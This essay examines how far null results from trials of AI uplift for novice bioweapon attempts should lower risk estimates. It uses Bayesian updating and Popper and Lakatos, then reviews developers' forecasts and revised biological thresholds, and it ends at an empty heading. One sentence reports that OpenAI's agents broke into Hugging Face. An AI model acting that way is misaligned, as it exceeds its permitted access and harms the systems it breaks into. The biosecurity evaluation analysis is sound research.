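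They need not accept that better models explain the whole change, though. RAND's teams had seven weeks, and one of their models often refused to answer, whereas Anthropic's participants had two days and a version of Claude without safeguards. A short deadline favours whoever has the faster source of information, so part of the difference between the two studies' results probably comes from their design.

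The comparison within Anthropic's exercise is cleaner, since the multiples for all three models came from Deloitte's updated rubric. Sonnet 4 did only slightly better than Sonnet 3.7, although Anthropic had tested an early version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the final one. Most of the improvement came with Opus 4, the larger model, which fits the claim that a stronger model can succeed where a weaker one has not. But another test in the same round showed no improvement. Opus 4 did better than the experts on 17 of Deloitte's 33 questions about biological weapons, and Sonnet 3.7 had done so on 18. Anthropic thought the grading of that test was unreliable.

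### "The next model" has no date

The proponents' reply is weakest on which future model they mean. The abstract by Gopal and colleagues gives no date. A SecureBio employee commenting on *Propaganda or Science* expected models without safeguards to meet both of 1a3orn's principles "soon if not already". Another commenter saw broad agreement among people who work on AI safety that openly releasing some future systems might add unacceptable biological risk, but little agreement on which ones.

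1a3orn made the same complaint about *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, writing that the policy paper's factual claims are about models that could be indefinitely far away, but its recommendations are for things governments should start doing now. If we take the footnote literally, the paper's claim is close to a truism, since nobody thinks developers should release a model whose risks outweigh its benefits. Yet the paper says earlier that it is "prudent to assume" that the next generation could be capable enough to cause extreme harm.

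The footnote and the passage don't strictly contradict each other, because people can plan for something without predicting it. Engineers design buildings for earthquakes they don't expect in any given year, but they also estimate how often such earthquakes occur. A planning assumption without an estimate can support new rules just as a forecast would, and nobody has to defend it if the next generation of models turns out to be harmless.

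A null result also matters less when a claim has no date. If someone predicts that models will give novices dangerous uplift within two years, a well-run trial that finds no uplift near the end of that period counts against the prediction. The same trial barely affects a claim that this will happen eventually. The undated claim may still be true, but its supporters can't cite the fact that it survived such a trial as evidence for it.

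Some proponents did give dates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Congress in 2023 that models could fill in only some of the harder steps in producing a biological weapon, and did so unreliably. He said that extrapolating to the models expected in two to three years suggested "a substantial risk" that they would fill in all the missing pieces unless developers added safeguards. That period ends in 2026, and the results so far are mixed. Anthropic could not rule out dangerous help from Opus 4 in 2025, which fits the forecast. But the 2025 laboratory trial found no significant benefit for novices, and Anthropic has since described the help that Claude Sonnet 5 gives them as limited. Amodei can't be shown to have been wrong, because he put no number on "substantial", but he did say when to check his forecast.

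Proponents who don't want to guess at release dates could name a level of capability instead. Suppose one had claimed in spring 2025, when SecureBio introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, that any model scoring above the average expert on it would noticeably help novices in a laboratory. Leading models had already passed that mark, so the 2025 trial would have counted against the claim, and "wait for the next model" would not have been an adequate reply.

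## How much a null result should lower the estimate

A proponent who names a date or a level of capability can be shown to be wrong, for example by a null result. Once they have said what they expected, they can calculate how far that result should lower their estimate.

### The rule

Let H stand for the claim in dispute, for example that some coming model will give untrained people dangerous uplift. P(H) is the probability someone gives to H before a trial, and P(H|null) is the probability they should give it after a null result. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, connects the two:

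P(H|null) = P(null|H) × P(H) / P(null)

Here P(null|H) is the chance of a null result if H is true, and P(null) is the overall chance of a null result, whether H is true or false. The updated estimate is therefore the share of P(null) that comes from the case where H is true.

The rule works the same way for a positive result. Putting the two together gives conservation of expected evidence:

P(H) = P(H|null) × P(null) + P(H|positive) × P(positive)

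The right-hand side is an average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is. An average can't be lower than both of the numbers that go into it, so if a positive result would raise someone's estimate, a null result must lower it. The skeptics are right about this, whatever the facts about biology or AI.

A null result may lower the estimate only slightly. Suppose one proponent gives H a probability of 0.5, thinks a trial of the present model has only a 5 percent chance of finding uplift, and would move to 0.9 if it did. After a null result, they should move to 0.48. A second proponent also starts at 0.5, but gives the trial a 50 percent chance of finding uplift and would move to 0.7 if it did. After a null result, they should drop to 0.3. A proponent may fairly treat the null result as minor news, but only if they really expected it before the trial.

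Eliezer Yudkowsky named the rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* and illustrated it with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. Accusers treated a wicked life as proof of guilt, but also a good one, because witches supposedly pretended to be virtuous. They likewise took both fear and calm in prison as proof. Spee noticed this because he had heard many confessions, whereas people who followed a single case heard only half of the reasoning. Yudkowsky gives this as the reason scientists write down their predictions in advance. After a trial of an AI model, the public also hears only how people interpret the result that occurred, and has to guess how they would have interpreted the other result.

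Real trials have more than two possible results. Someone could reasonably become more worried after a null result in which both groups do well, as in Anthropic's pilot, as long as they would have become less worried if both groups had failed. So a trial in which hardly any novices finish the core tasks, as happened in 2025, should reassure anyone who found the pilot alarming.

A proponent's overall estimate can still rise in a year with a null result if other evidence raises it by more, such as the release of a model much better at biology than anyone expected. An improvement the proponent had already predicted can't offset a null result, because the prediction was already part of the estimate. If someone expected benchmark scores to climb by ten points and they do, that is no reason to be more worried than before.

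### Four generations of models

Suppose a proponent thinks there is a 0.5 probability that at least one of the next four generations of models will give novices dangerous uplift. They also think that, if this happens, each of the four generations is equally likely to be the first to do so. Researchers test each generation when it comes out, and their tests are perfect.

The calculation is like searching for a prize that is equally likely to be in any of eight boxes. Four boxes are numbered for the four generations, and the other four are labelled "none of these". Each null result removes one numbered box. After the first, three of the seven remaining boxes are numbered, so the probability of the claim falls from 4/8, or 0.50, to 3/7, or 0.43. The probability that the next model crosses the line rises from 1/8, or 0.125, to 1/7, or 0.14.

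The method comes from Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, who studied how people reason when they look for something that may not be there. Their main example was a letter with an 80 percent chance of being somewhere in a desk with eight drawers. In general, if the probability at the start is p, there are n places to look and the first i of them are empty, then:

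P(H) = p(n − i) / (n − ip)

Dividing that by the number of places left gives the chance of success in the next one. The table shows this calculation for the four generations, along with a second version of the claim that has no limit, discussed below.

| Null results so far | P(H), four-generation limit | Chance the next model crosses | P(H), no limit | Chance the next model crosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
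| 0 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

With the limit, confidence in the claim falls from 0.50 to 0.20 over three null results, while the chance that the next model is dangerous rises from 0.125 to 0.20. Falk and colleagues describe police who search a neighbourhood house by house for an escaped prisoner after a tip from a usually reliable source. The police are right to be more alert at each new door, even though the chance that the prisoner is in the neighbourhood keeps falling. Similarly, a proponent who worries more about the next model after a null result isn't necessarily dodging the evidence.

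In this example, each of the four models has the same 0.125 chance, before any testing, of being the first to cross. After a null result, the next model looks riskier only because fewer candidates remain. The proponent also has to accept that each null result makes the claim as a whole less likely. The bottom row contains zeros because the claim covered only four models, so a fourth null result shows that it is false.

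Only someone who was certain at the start avoids the steady fall. In a story that Falk and colleagues retell, Sherlock Holmes is sure that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl, so each empty bust makes him more hopeful about the next. A proponent who is certain that one of the four generations will cross the line would put the chance for the next model at 0.25, then 0.33, 0.5 and finally 1. Each of the first three null results would make this person more alarmed about the next model without making them less confident that the line will be crossed, and a fourth would contradict them outright. Skeptics have this proponent in mind. The proponent's mistake is the initial certainty, since the growing alarm follows correctly from it.

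People find this reasoning hard. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students the desk problem and a similar one about a late bus. Only 12 saw both that the overall chance falls and that the chance for the next drawer rises, and none worked out the right numbers. Some refused to change the estimate, like the student who wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Others subtracted ten percentage points for every empty drawer, which lowers the estimate too fast. After seven empty drawers, this gives 10 percent instead of the correct 33 percent.

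In the argument about AI, a proponent whose estimate has not changed after three null results is making the same mistake as the student who stuck to 80 percent. A skeptic who subtracts an eighth each time makes the other mistake, and would be at 0.125 after three null results when the evidence supports 0.20.

### Without a deadline

Now suppose the proponent drops the limit of four generations. They say only that if models can give novices dangerous uplift at all, each new generation has a 25 percent chance of doing so when no earlier one has. Falk and colleagues compare this to a drunk man trying his keys in the dark who can't set aside the ones that have failed, so his chance of picking the right one never improves.

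As the last two columns of the table show, the first null result lowers P(H) by as much as before, but later ones lower it more slowly. After eight null results, P(H) would be 0.09. It approaches zero but never reaches it, so no number of null results would refute the claim outright, as they could have when it had a deadline.

The chance that the next model crosses the line now also falls with each null result. This is a problem for a proponent who claims that each null result makes the next model more worrying but refuses to set a deadline. The worry grew in the first version because the candidates were running out, which can't happen without a limit.

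A proponent could object that the chance isn't constant, because the trend argument holds that models keep improving. Suppose that, if the claim is true, the first generation has a 10 percent chance of crossing, the second 20 percent, the third 30 percent and so on. The chance that the next model crosses then starts at 0.05 and rises to 0.13 after three null results, before slipping to 0.12 after the fourth. So the proponent can become more worried about the next model for a while. But their confidence in the claim falls from 0.50 to 0.23 over the four results, slightly further than when the chance was constant. The first null result lowers it by less than three points and the fourth by about ten. The faster someone thinks models are approaching the danger line, the more their confidence should fall when the latest model turns out not to have crossed it. This version of the claim also has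 a deadline, even if its author never mentions one, because a chance that rises by ten points each time reaches certainty at the tenth generation.

An undated claim can also be so weak that null results barely lower its probability. If H gave each generation only a 5 percent chance of crossing, four null results would lower P(H) from 0.50 to 0.45. Muehlhauser and Salamon made a similar point in 2012 about forecasts of human-level AI, in a passage reprinted alongside Falk and colleagues' chapter. They imagined tossing a weighted coin each year to decide whether such AI arrives. The 56 years that had passed without it almost rule out a coin with a 10 percent chance each year, but they don't help anyone choose between an arrival expected in 200 years and one expected in two million.

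A null result about biological uplift is mostly evidence against the danger coming soon. A proponent may still reasonably think that some model will eventually be dangerous. But most proposals to restrict models now depend on the danger coming soon, so a null result can considerably weaken the case for them while hardly changing anyone's view of the long-run risk.

### Tests that can miss

A trial can fail to find uplift that exists, so we use the likelihood ratio to measure how strongly a null result counts against uplift. This ratio is the chance of a null result if the model gives uplift, divided by the chance of one if it doesn't. A ratio of 1 means that a null result is equally likely either way and should not change the estimate. The further the ratio is below 1, the more a null result should lower the estimate.

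The likelihood ratio is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 0.5 is odds of 1 to 1, and we multiply those odds by the ratio to get the new odds.

A trial's statistical power is the chance that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. A trial with 80 percent power misses a real effect of that size 20 percent of the time. If the model doesn't help and the trial has a 5 percent false alarm rate, the chance of a null result is 95 percent. The likelihood ratio is 0.20 divided by 0.95, or about 0.21, so someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance that the model gave uplift of that size should now lower it to about 17 percent.

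A null result from a very small trial is much weaker evidence. In an eight-person trial with four people in each group, the difference is statistically reliable only if everyone with the model succeeds and everyone without it fails. Suppose the model really did raise a novice's chance of success from 25 percent to 75 percent, which would be a huge effect. The trial would still detect it only about one time in ten. A null result would therefore be about 90 percent likely if the model helped that much and almost certain if it didn't help, so it should lower an estimate of 0.50 only to 0.47. In this case, a proponent who says that a null result from eight people hardly matters is right.

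A trial's power depends not only on its size but also on how large an effect we're looking for and how many people succeed without help. By the usual approximation, a trial with 100 people in each group has a little over an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50 to 70 percent. If the task is so hard that only 5 percent succeed without a model, the same trial has only about a one-in-four chance of detecting that a model has doubled the rate to 10 percent. Its null result should then lower an estimate of 0.50 to about 0.44. So a harder task, which makes a trial more realistic, can also make its null result less informative.

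The same null result can be strong evidence against a large effect and hardly any evidence against a small one. The 2024 RAND study of attack plans, for example, was too small to detect a modest gain but would very probably have detected a gain large enough to make the plans workable. "The study found no uplift" and "the study was too small to find uplift" can both be true of one study because they refer to effects of different sizes. People who use these phrases against each other rarely say which size they mean. They could settle much of the disagreement by agreeing on how much uplift would be dangerous and then checking whether the trial could have detected that much.

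A trial's statistical power helps us judge how much a null result should lower the estimate for the model tested, but not for the next model. That depends on why novices got no benefit, which people usually explain only after seeing the result.

### What a claim has to forbid

In *Science*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1957) traced his views on testing to Vienna in 1919, where he had begun to distrust theories that explained everything. He once described a child's case to the psychologist Alfred Adler, who immediately explained it by his theory of inferiority feelings, though he had never seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience", and Popper replied that it was presumably now thousand-and-one-fold. Popper thought Adler's theory could explain a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one equally well, so neither man's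 behaviour could count as evidence for it.

Popper contrasted this with Einstein's theory of gravity, which predicted that stars near the sun would appear slightly shifted during an eclipse. If astronomers had found no shift, the theory would have been refuted. He concluded that a scientific theory has to rule out some observations, and that a confirmation counts only when the prediction was risky. He called it a "typical soothsayer's trick" to make predictions so vague that they can hardly fail.

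The four-generation claim passes Popper's test because four null results in a row would refute it, whereas no result could refute a bare statement that some future model will be dangerous. Rising scores on biology benchmarks, the evidence that proponents like best, confirm very little about the danger from novices who use these models, because nearly everyone expected the scores to rise, including people who doubt that a chatbot can teach laboratory skills. A prediction that a particular model would improve novices' laboratory results would be risky in Popper's sense, because many informed people expect it to fail.

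Popper separated the question of whether a theory is scientific from the question of whether it is true. He noted that pseudo-science may stumble on the truth, and he thought Freud and Adler had probably seen some important things correctly. So if the moving-goalposts objection succeeds against a proponent, it shows that they have not yet tested their claim. Skeptics who conclude that future models will be harmless need another argument.

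Popper's demand is also too strict for claims about chances, as Imre Lakatos pointed out in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*. No finite number of observations can strictly disprove a probabilistic theory. Null results cannot refute the undated claim with a 25 percent chance per generation, for example, but eight of them lower its probability from 50 percent to less than 10 percent. Popper himself allowed that some theories are more testable than others. For a forecast, it is usually more useful to ask how quickly null results would lower its probability, which requires the proponent to give a number, with or without a deadline. Without a number, as in "a future model could be dangerous," nobody can work out how much credibility the claim should lose.

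### When an explanation for failure is fair

Popper conceded that people can always rescue a failed theory by adding an assumption afterward, but he thought that doing so destroyed or at least lowered the theory's scientific status. His colleague Lakatos thought that good scientists do it constantly and are often right to.

Imre Lakatos told a story about a physicist who finds a planet straying from the path Newton's laws predict. The physicist suggests that an unseen planet is pulling on it. When a bigger telescope finds nothing, he suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding the second planet. A satellite finds no cloud, so he suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. Nobody finds the field either, but physicists still don't give up Newton's theory. Researchers could check each of these excuses, and any one of them would have been a triumph if it had proved true.

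*Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (Lakatos, 1968) explains that every test relies on background theories about the instruments and conditions, so a failed prediction shows that something is wrong without showing whether it is the theory being tested or one of the background theories. A laboratory trial of AI help relies on many such assumptions. The participants have to resemble real novices, know how to get good answers from a model and have enough time, and the harmless tasks have to need the same skills as the dangerous ones. A proponent who blames one of these assumptions for a null result may well be right.

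A null result can come from a weak test or from a real absence, and history has examples of both. If the earth moves around the sun, the nearest stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, astronomers saw no such shift for nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his theory in 1543. Those null results were almost worthless as evidence against the theory, because the shift was too small for any instrument to detect until 1838. Mercury's orbit is an example of a real absence. It drifted in a way that Newton's theory could explain only if some unknown body was pulling on the planet. No such body existed, and Einstein's theory eventually explained the drift.

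Historical comparisons don't help much here, whether proponents compare themselves to Copernicus or skeptics compare them to the people who kept looking for a body near Mercury. People can say "we couldn't see it yet" whether or not it's true.

In *Science as Successful Prediction* (Lakatos, 1970), Lakatos offered a better test, which is that each revision of a theory has to predict some new and unexpected fact, and some of those predictions have to come true. He called a series of revisions that passes this test progressive, and one that fails it degenerating. His usual example of a degenerating series was Marxism, which had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialized country. When it happened in Russia, Marxists explained why, as they did for each later surprise, but their explanations never led to a successful new prediction.

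SecureBio and RAND found that the models in the 2025 trial often gave incorrect advice. Taken alone, that finding explains only the null result that prompted it, but it has consequences we can test. If bad advice was the main problem, novices should have done better on the steps where the advice was correct, and repeating the trial with a model that makes far fewer of these mistakes should produce a measurable gain. If it doesn't, bad advice wasn't the main problem.

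Another common explanation is that the participants didn't know how to use the model well. This is even easier to check, because researchers could give some novices a day of training and run the trial again with the same model. But the claim that the next model will be better can't be tested until someone says how much better, at what and by when.

Under Bayes' rule, a proponent who explains a null result only after seeing it should still lower their estimate, but it's easy to avoid doing so by accident. Suppose that before a trial they thought there was a 50 percent chance that the model could give novices uplift. They also thought that, even if it could, there was a 30 percent chance the trial would find none, perhaps because the advice might turn out to be poor. If the trial then finds no uplift, and that result was 95 percent likely if the model couldn't give any, their estimate should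 fall from 0.50 to 0.24. But after reading the transcripts, they may feel that advice that bad was bound to produce a null result. They would then replace the 30 percent with 100 percent, which leaves their estimate almost unchanged. The formula requires the probability they would have given before they knew the result.

The proponent in this example can keep the explanation, but almost all of their remaining confidence now depends on it. The next trial therefore matters much more, because if a model that gives good advice also fails to help novices, very little of that confidence will remain.

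Lakatos didn't say when to give up on a line of research. He thought a degenerating one could recover, so a proponent who has offered three bad explanations might still have a good fourth one. Bayes' rule is more useful here because it lowers the estimate a little with each failure, and nobody has to decide when to give up.

Skeptics explain away awkward results too, and the same test applies to them. RAND credited its highest-scoring team's plan to careful reading rather than to the team's model. It could have checked this by seeing whether equally careful readers did as well without a model. A better example is the skeptics' answer to Anthropic's planning exercise, that better plans don't matter much because information isn't what holds attackers back. This implies that models will help novices little in a laboratory. Peppin and colleagues made the underlying argument in 2024, before the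 2025 trial found no significant benefit, so they can claim a successful prediction. How strongly it supports their argument depends on how likely the trial was to detect a benefit.

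## What proponents said in advance would change their minds

Proponents can earn credit for predictions too, if they said beforehand what they expected, by when, and what would prove them wrong. Since 2023, most have said what they expected, a few have given a date, and almost none have said what would prove them wrong.

### The forecast that ran out in July 2026

The best-known deadline comes from Dario Amodei's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, described "medium-term" risks that would arrive in two to three years, and worried most about the misuse of biology. He reasoned from trends in computing. Developers were using two to five times as many chips each year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and training methods were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Together, these trends meant that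 the effective computing power behind leading models grew roughly 6- to 20-fold a year, and he expected scientific ability to grow with it.

On this basis, he forecast "a substantial risk" that systems would fill in every missing step by 2025 or 2026, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place." A day later, Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) gave the same timeframe for models without safeguards.

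Whether anything could have refuted Amodei's view depends first on what "substantial" meant. Suppose someone thought his view and a skeptic's were equally likely to be right, and the skeptic gave such systems a 5 percent chance of arriving by July 2026. If "substantial" meant an 80 percent chance and the systems didn't arrive, their confidence in Amodei's view should have fallen from 50 to 17 percent. If it meant a 20 percent chance, their confidence should have fallen only to 46 percent. Amodei could have accepted either reading afterwards.

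The condition about guardrails causes a different problem. Anthropic had already added safeguards by the time Amodei testified, so if the forecast was about attacks, a lack of attacks could never count against it. If it was about what models can do, it is testable, because researchers can study a model with its safeguards removed. The condition was also missing from the spoken version quoted in *AI could deliver bioweapons capabilities to bad actors, safety chief warns* (Kasperowicz, 2023). There Amodei said the systems would enable "many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks", which is a bolder claim and easier to get wrong.

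If the forecast was about capability, it had not come true when its window opened in 2025. Even plans people wrote with Claude Opus 4 contained critical errors, and novices in the laboratory trial got no significant benefit. But according to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety documents, Anthropic judged in spring 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the company's threshold for significantly helping people with basic technical training make known weapons. Premise 2 of the trend argument assumes that the strongest models fall short of giving novices dangerous help, and Anthropic no longer thinks this about its own models.

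This is close to what Amodei predicted, and it came before his deadline. But Anthropic made both the forecast and the judgment that seems to fulfil it. One reason the notes list is that the model saves even experts a lot of time, but the threshold concerns whether novices succeed. A hands-on trial of novices using a 2026 model would be a much better check, but nobody has published one.

Evidence from real use doesn't settle the matter either. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that the company had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development. Because these users were scientists, the case reveals little about novices. It also doesn't show how much Claude would have helped them if they hadn't been blocked.

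Nothing could have refuted Amodei's written forecast outright by July 2026, though a run of poor results from the newest models would have badly weakened it. Anthropic's post the next day made a more useful claim, that a model's advantage over the internet alone was "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". The post said this could be checked by comparing each new generation of models with a search engine. Anthropic later ran a similar test, the planning exercise in which people's advantage over the internet-only group grew with each newer Claude model. The claim held up for written plans, and a flat trend would have counted against it.

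### OpenAI's forecast about its own label

OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (18 June 2025) that it expected "upcoming AI models" to reach High in biology, its label for models that could meaningfully help novices. Its o3 model was still below that level.

OpenAI gave no date. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, was slightly more specific in an interview quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk* (2025), saying he expected "some of the successors of our o3 reasoning model to hit that level." His prediction would be wrong only if every successor fell short, which can't be shown while more successors could still be released.

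OpenAI has since classified several models as High, including GPT-6 Astra, so the forecast came true. But OpenAI decides when to apply the label, and it can do so as a precaution without evidence that any novice has received meaningful help. OpenAI admitted that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how people would make a weapon. It also considered it unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how many safeguards were enough. That is a good reason to act early, but it means we can't use the label to judge whether the trend argument was right.

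The definition is also vague. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that it is unclear whether a High model must enable 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. According to Transformer, OpenAI was still describing GPT-5.2 in December 2025 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. Unless the definition specifies how many novices are too many, a developer can keep describing a model as on the cusp for as long as it likes.

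### Estimates tied to a trial result

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the Center for the Governance of AI, supplied such a number. Luca Righetti considered individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic, and asked what a test result would imply about the yearly risk. He set two thresholds that a model would have to cross:

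1. A randomised trial finds that the model raises the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering who can synthesise an influenza virus by ten percentage points.
2. The model helps people write attack plans that a panel of experts, like the one in RAND's 2024 study, judges satisfactory.

Righetti then estimated the risk in six stages, separately for biologists with doctorates, science and engineering graduates, and everyone else. He estimated how many people are in each group, what share could make a virus in a laboratory, what share the authorities would catch or stop, what share would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die.

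The largest change is among the graduates. Righetti estimated that there are about 20 million of them and assumed that AI would raise the share who could make a virus from 1 percent to 11 percent, or from 200,000 people to 2.2 million. He also assumed that the share who would try would double, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million. The number who both could and would try therefore rises 22-fold. A laboratory trial using harmless tasks can test the elevenfold increase in ability, but not whether AI makes people more willing to attempt an attack.

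Righetti estimated that crossing both thresholds without new safeguards would raise the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent. His 90 percent range for the higher figure was 0.15 to 13 percent. Six experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the model and estimated a rise from 0.1 percent to 0.6 percent. Righetti's central estimate implies about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which he valued at about $100 billion, the level at which OpenAI defines harm as severe.

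Righetti didn't say how likely any model is to cross these thresholds, or when, so he made no forecast that could fail. But his method can be used to calculate how much a null result should lower a risk estimate. Someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a particular model crosses both thresholds should put the yearly risk halfway between 0.15 and 1.0 percent, or at about 0.58 percent. If a trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting the ten-point gain finds nothing, the 50 percent should fall to 17 percent, and the yearly risk to about 0.30 percent. Such a trial is feasible, since by the usual approximation it needs about 90 people in each group to detect a rise from 1 to 11 percent.

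The Forecasting Research Institute also asked biosecurity experts and skilled forecasters for conditional estimates in a 2025 survey. The typical expert put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models reached certain capabilities. One was matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, which most of the experts did not expect before 2030. SecureBio's tests suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already done this in 2025. Most of the experts therefore seem to have underestimated how soon models would reach this capability, which favours the proponents' argument.

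Their forecast about epidemics is much harder to check. A decade without such an epidemic would barely distinguish the two rates, because its chance is about 97 percent at the lower rate and 86 percent at the higher one. But researchers can test the experts' assumption that a model this good at answering virologists' questions would help people make a virus. Anyone who raised their estimate because of o3's score should lower it, at least partly, if novices with similar models do no better in a laboratory than novices without them. Some forecasters stated beforehand how much the result of the 2025 trial would change their estimates.

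SecureBio made a broader forecast in 2026 in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, named after Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed governments. SecureBio expects a model to cross into dangerous biological capability in a similar way, partly because an index combining several biology benchmarks has risen from one generation of models to the next. It gave no date and thought the danger was unlikely to appear as "a single, clear line". That may be realistic, but without a line nobody can say that the moment failed to come. A reader asked in the comments how anyone would show that a higher index score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory, which a forecast based on the index needs to answer.

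### The record

The table covers forecasts and conditional estimates. "None stated" means that the forecaster didn't say what would count as failure, even if a reader could infer a criterion.

| Who and when | What they predicted | By when | What would count as failure | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023 | "Substantial risk" that systems without safeguards fill in all the missing steps | July 2025 to July 2026 | None stated | Anthropic judged in 2026 that Mythos Preview had probably crossed its novice threshold; the 2025 trial found no significant benefit |
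| Anthropic, July 2023 | Risks from models without safeguards may become real; a small advantage over the internet is growing | July 2025 to July 2026 | None stated, though it named an experiment to repeat | People's written plans improved more with each newer Claude model |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | Upcoming models reach High in biology | No date | None stated | OpenAI now labels models High, as a precaution |
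| Righetti, 2025 | Yearly epidemic risk from lone attackers rises from 0.15% to 1.0% if a model crosses two thresholds | No date | For the thresholds, a trial gain below ten points; for the risk, none stated | No published trial has measured influenza synthesis |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | Yearly epidemic risk rises from 0.3% to 1.5% if models reach stated capabilities | Most experts expected the virology capability after 2030 | None stated for the risk | o3 appears to have reached the virology capability in 2025 |
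| SecureBio, 2026 | A model crosses into dangerous biological capability | No date | None stated | Still open |

Only the two 2023 forecasts gave a date by which the danger would arrive. Righetti was the only one to make his estimate depend on the result of a laboratory trial, and he did not predict that result.

### How the developers changed their thresholds

Developers also state in advance what would worry them, through the capability thresholds in their safety policies. Anthropic and OpenAI have changed theirs repeatedly.

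Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, each requiring stronger protections than the last. Anthropic promised to define the fourth level by the time its models reached the third. It first applied the third level in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, but Transformer reported in early 2026 that Anthropic still had not officially defined the fourth. The forum post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* describes a threshold that Anthropic added to the policy in October 2024, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together.

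Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and published four more versions by July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) asks developers for a strong argument that their models are safe, instead of assigning each model a level. It separates two kinds of help with chemical and biological weapons, which the company's safety reports call CB-1 and CB-2:

- CB-1 covers known weapons. A model crosses it by significantly helping people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
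- CB-2 covers new weapons. A model crosses it by replacing the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, for weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

Anthropic changed the wording of its CB-2 threshold on 26 May 2026. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to company documents, the earlier version referred to assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new version requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists. Anthropic called this a clarification, but assisting a team sounds easier than replacing a world-leading specialist. A few weeks later, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2.

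The change doesn't prove that Anthropic moved the line to keep its new model below it, because companies often find problems with a definition only when they try to apply it. But anyone comparing the verdict on Mythos 5 with verdicts from before May has to allow for the different wording. Skeptics usually accuse proponents of moving the goalposts to keep people alarmed, whereas this change made it harder for Anthropic to declare that a model had crossed the line.

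In April 2025, OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" risk levels and kept only High and Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above medium risk, and would now consider releasing a High model with suitable safeguards. By June, when OpenAI predicted that its models would reach High in biology, reaching that level had changed from a reason not to release a model to a reason to add protections.

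In August 2026, OpenAI began rewriting the framework after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Although a cybersecurity incident prompted the rewrite, the new version may also change what the biological levels mean.

### The latest classifications

OpenAI's most recent decision came on 30 October 2026, when it released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reported that OpenAI rated the model High, not Critical, in biology. It has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions, and only organisations that OpenAI approves can use it.

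Astra and GPT-Rosalind-6 have identical weights, so comparing their scores is an unusually clean check on OpenAI's practice of counting refusals as correct answers. On the test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, Astra refused 29.2 percent of the questions. It scored 63.3 percent with refusals counted as wrong and 90 percent with them counted as correct. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused only 9.4 percent and scored 78.3 percent and 85.0 percent on the same two measures. The 90 percent therefore probably overstated what Astra knows, and the 63.3 percent certainly understated it. GPT-Rosalind-6 passes the 80 percent threshold only if some of its refusals count as correct, but it got more than eight in ten of the questions it did answer right, so it would probably pass if it refused nothing.

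After the adjustment, the model exceeds the High threshold on three of OpenAI's four tests, the same number as Astra. OpenAI cautioned that the tests measure specific abilities and don't fully assess a model's capacity to cause biological harm. The same day, it lowered Astra's published score on World-Class Bio, SecureBio's test of specialist knowledge, from 61.6 to 59.2 percent. SecureBio had tested Astra with web search and the comparison models without it. The correction slightly increases the drop from GPT-5.6 Sol's 67.6 percent.

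As of 2026, Mythos Preview has probably crossed Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, and Mythos 5 has not crossed CB-2. In 2025, Anthropic said only that it could not rule out that Opus 4 would give novices dangerous help. When it released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it justified the same safeguards by the model's "demonstrated capabilities", Transformer reported. Anthropic made this stronger claim in the same month that the results of the laboratory trial came out.

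### What would loosen the safeguards

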